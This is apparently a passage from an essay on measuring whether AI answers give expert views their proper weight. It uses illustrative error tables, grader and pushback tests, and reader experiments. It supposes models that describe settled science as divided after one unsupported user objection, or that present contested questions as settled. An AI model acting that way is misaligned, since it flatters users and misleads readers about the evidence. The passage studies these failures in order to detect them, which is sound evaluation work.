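A model could pass every test on settled questions by always siding firmly with the majority. To catch this, a tester also needs contested questions and a way to score both kinds on the same scale. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

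Suppose the test has two factual questions, each with two possible answers. On the settled one, 97% of the relevant experts support one answer and 3% the other. On the contested one, they divide 50 to 50. These shares are the benchmark weights. The tester then estimates how much weight the model's answer gives to each view, meaning how credible it makes the view look, and calculates:

error = |weight in the answer − benchmark weight|

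| How the model answers | Error on the settled question | Error on the contested question |
|---|---|---|
| Always splits evenly | 0.47 | 0 |
| Always takes the majority view, or one side if there is no majority | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Gives each view its benchmark weight | 0 | 0 |

On the settled question, the model that splits evenly gives the main view a weight of 0.50 when it should give 0.97, an error of 0.47. The model that takes sides gives it 1.00, an error of only 0.03. On the contested question, the model that splits evenly has the smaller error. A tester who used only settled questions would therefore conclude that the model that takes sides is nearly perfect, and one who used only contested questions would conclude the same about the model that splits evenly.

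The tester should also report the two errors separately. In a test with nine settled questions for every contested one, the model that takes sides would average 0.077, which looks excellent even though the model presents every contested question as settled.

An error of 0.03 on a settled question is hardly a fault. If 3% of experts dissent, that doesn't mean they have a 3% chance of being right or that every answer should mention them. A sensible tester would ignore errors below a small limit, such as 0.05, and focus on answers that give both sides equal weight.

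Many questions have more than two answers. For these, the tester can add up the errors for all the views and halve the total, which gives the same result as before when there are only two. Suppose experts divide 60, 30 and 10 percent, and an answer treats the two largest camps as equals and leaves out the third, giving the views weights of 0.50, 0.50 and 0. The errors are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, so the method would catch this imbalance with a score of 0.20.

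Expert shares can serve as a benchmark only for questions of fact, and they are only as reliable as the survey or assessment behind them. They can't determine how much weight each side should get in a dispute about values, such as whether to have a carbon tax, because agreement among economists about the tax's effects doesn't settle whether it is worth the cost. For values, testers should instead check whether the answer covers the main positions and whether the people who hold each position recognise it as described. When a question mixes facts and values, testers can weight each factual part by expert shares and use these two checks for the rest.

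### Measuring weight

Word count is often a poor measure of how much weight an answer gives each view. Correcting a myth takes space, so an answer might spend half its length explaining why people came to believe that vaccines cause autism, and the other half on the studies that found no link. That answer is evenly split by word count, yet it gives the myth almost no weight. Another answer could describe the evidence for human-caused warming in nine sentences, then undermine it with a tenth saying that leading scientists now doubt that humans are the cause.

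Checking for a warning is no better, as the answers on chemotherapy show. They contained warnings, but a patient might remember the list.

It would be better to have someone read the answer and estimate, from the text alone, what share of experts hold each view. An AI grader could do this for thousands of answers if people checked a sample. If an answer says "97% of climate scientists agree," however, the grader can copy that number even when the rest of the answer treats the question as unsettled. The grader should therefore also rate how settled the question sounds overall, the judgment that opposing comments affected most among Koehler's readers.

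The test should then continue after the first answer. Suppose a model starts with a weight of 0.97 on the settled question, but one unsupported objection leads it to describe experts as divided. The weight falls to 0.60, and the error rises from 0 to 0.37. The tester can keep objecting for several turns and compare the result with a conversation in which the user only asks the model to check its work. On the contested question, the model may move towards the user's side if the user presents good evidence, but it should not do so just because the user insists. Accuracy can also vary by language, and in the UNESCO tests it fell from an average of 88.6% in English to 78.3% in Swahili.

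### What readers believe afterwards

A grader can only guess what readers will take from an answer, so the last step is to test it on readers. The tester would randomly assign people to read the model's answer, a plain statement of where the experts stand, or something unrelated, then ask them what share of experts they think hold each view. Suppose people who read only the statement put agreement among climate scientists at 90%, and people who read the full answer put it at 78%. Something in the answer lowered the estimate by 12 percentage points, even if the grader gave it a perfect score.

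The tester should calculate each reader's error before averaging. If half the readers of the contested answer conclude that all experts say yes and the other half conclude that all say no, their average estimate is the correct 50%, even though each reader is wrong by 50 points.

The choice of participants also affects the results. In an experiment reported in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. How credible they found the material depended mostly on their own characteristics, with higher ratings from those who already accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate change, knew ChatGPT or were younger. A panel of such people could make a poor answer look harmless, so the tester needs to include enough people who doubt the consensus to report their results separately.

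The tester should ask separately what readers themselves believe, because people can learn what experts think without changing their minds. Early studies cited in the review *Generative AI and health misinformation* give some reason to expect beliefs to change. In those studies, AI rebuttals reduced belief in false claims under some conditions, especially when the rebuttals were coherent, drew on evidence and took the form of a dialogue. On the settled question, the tester can check whether beliefs move towards the evidence and whether the change lasts a few weeks. The contested question has no correct belief, so it is more useful to ask readers to give the best argument for the side they reject.
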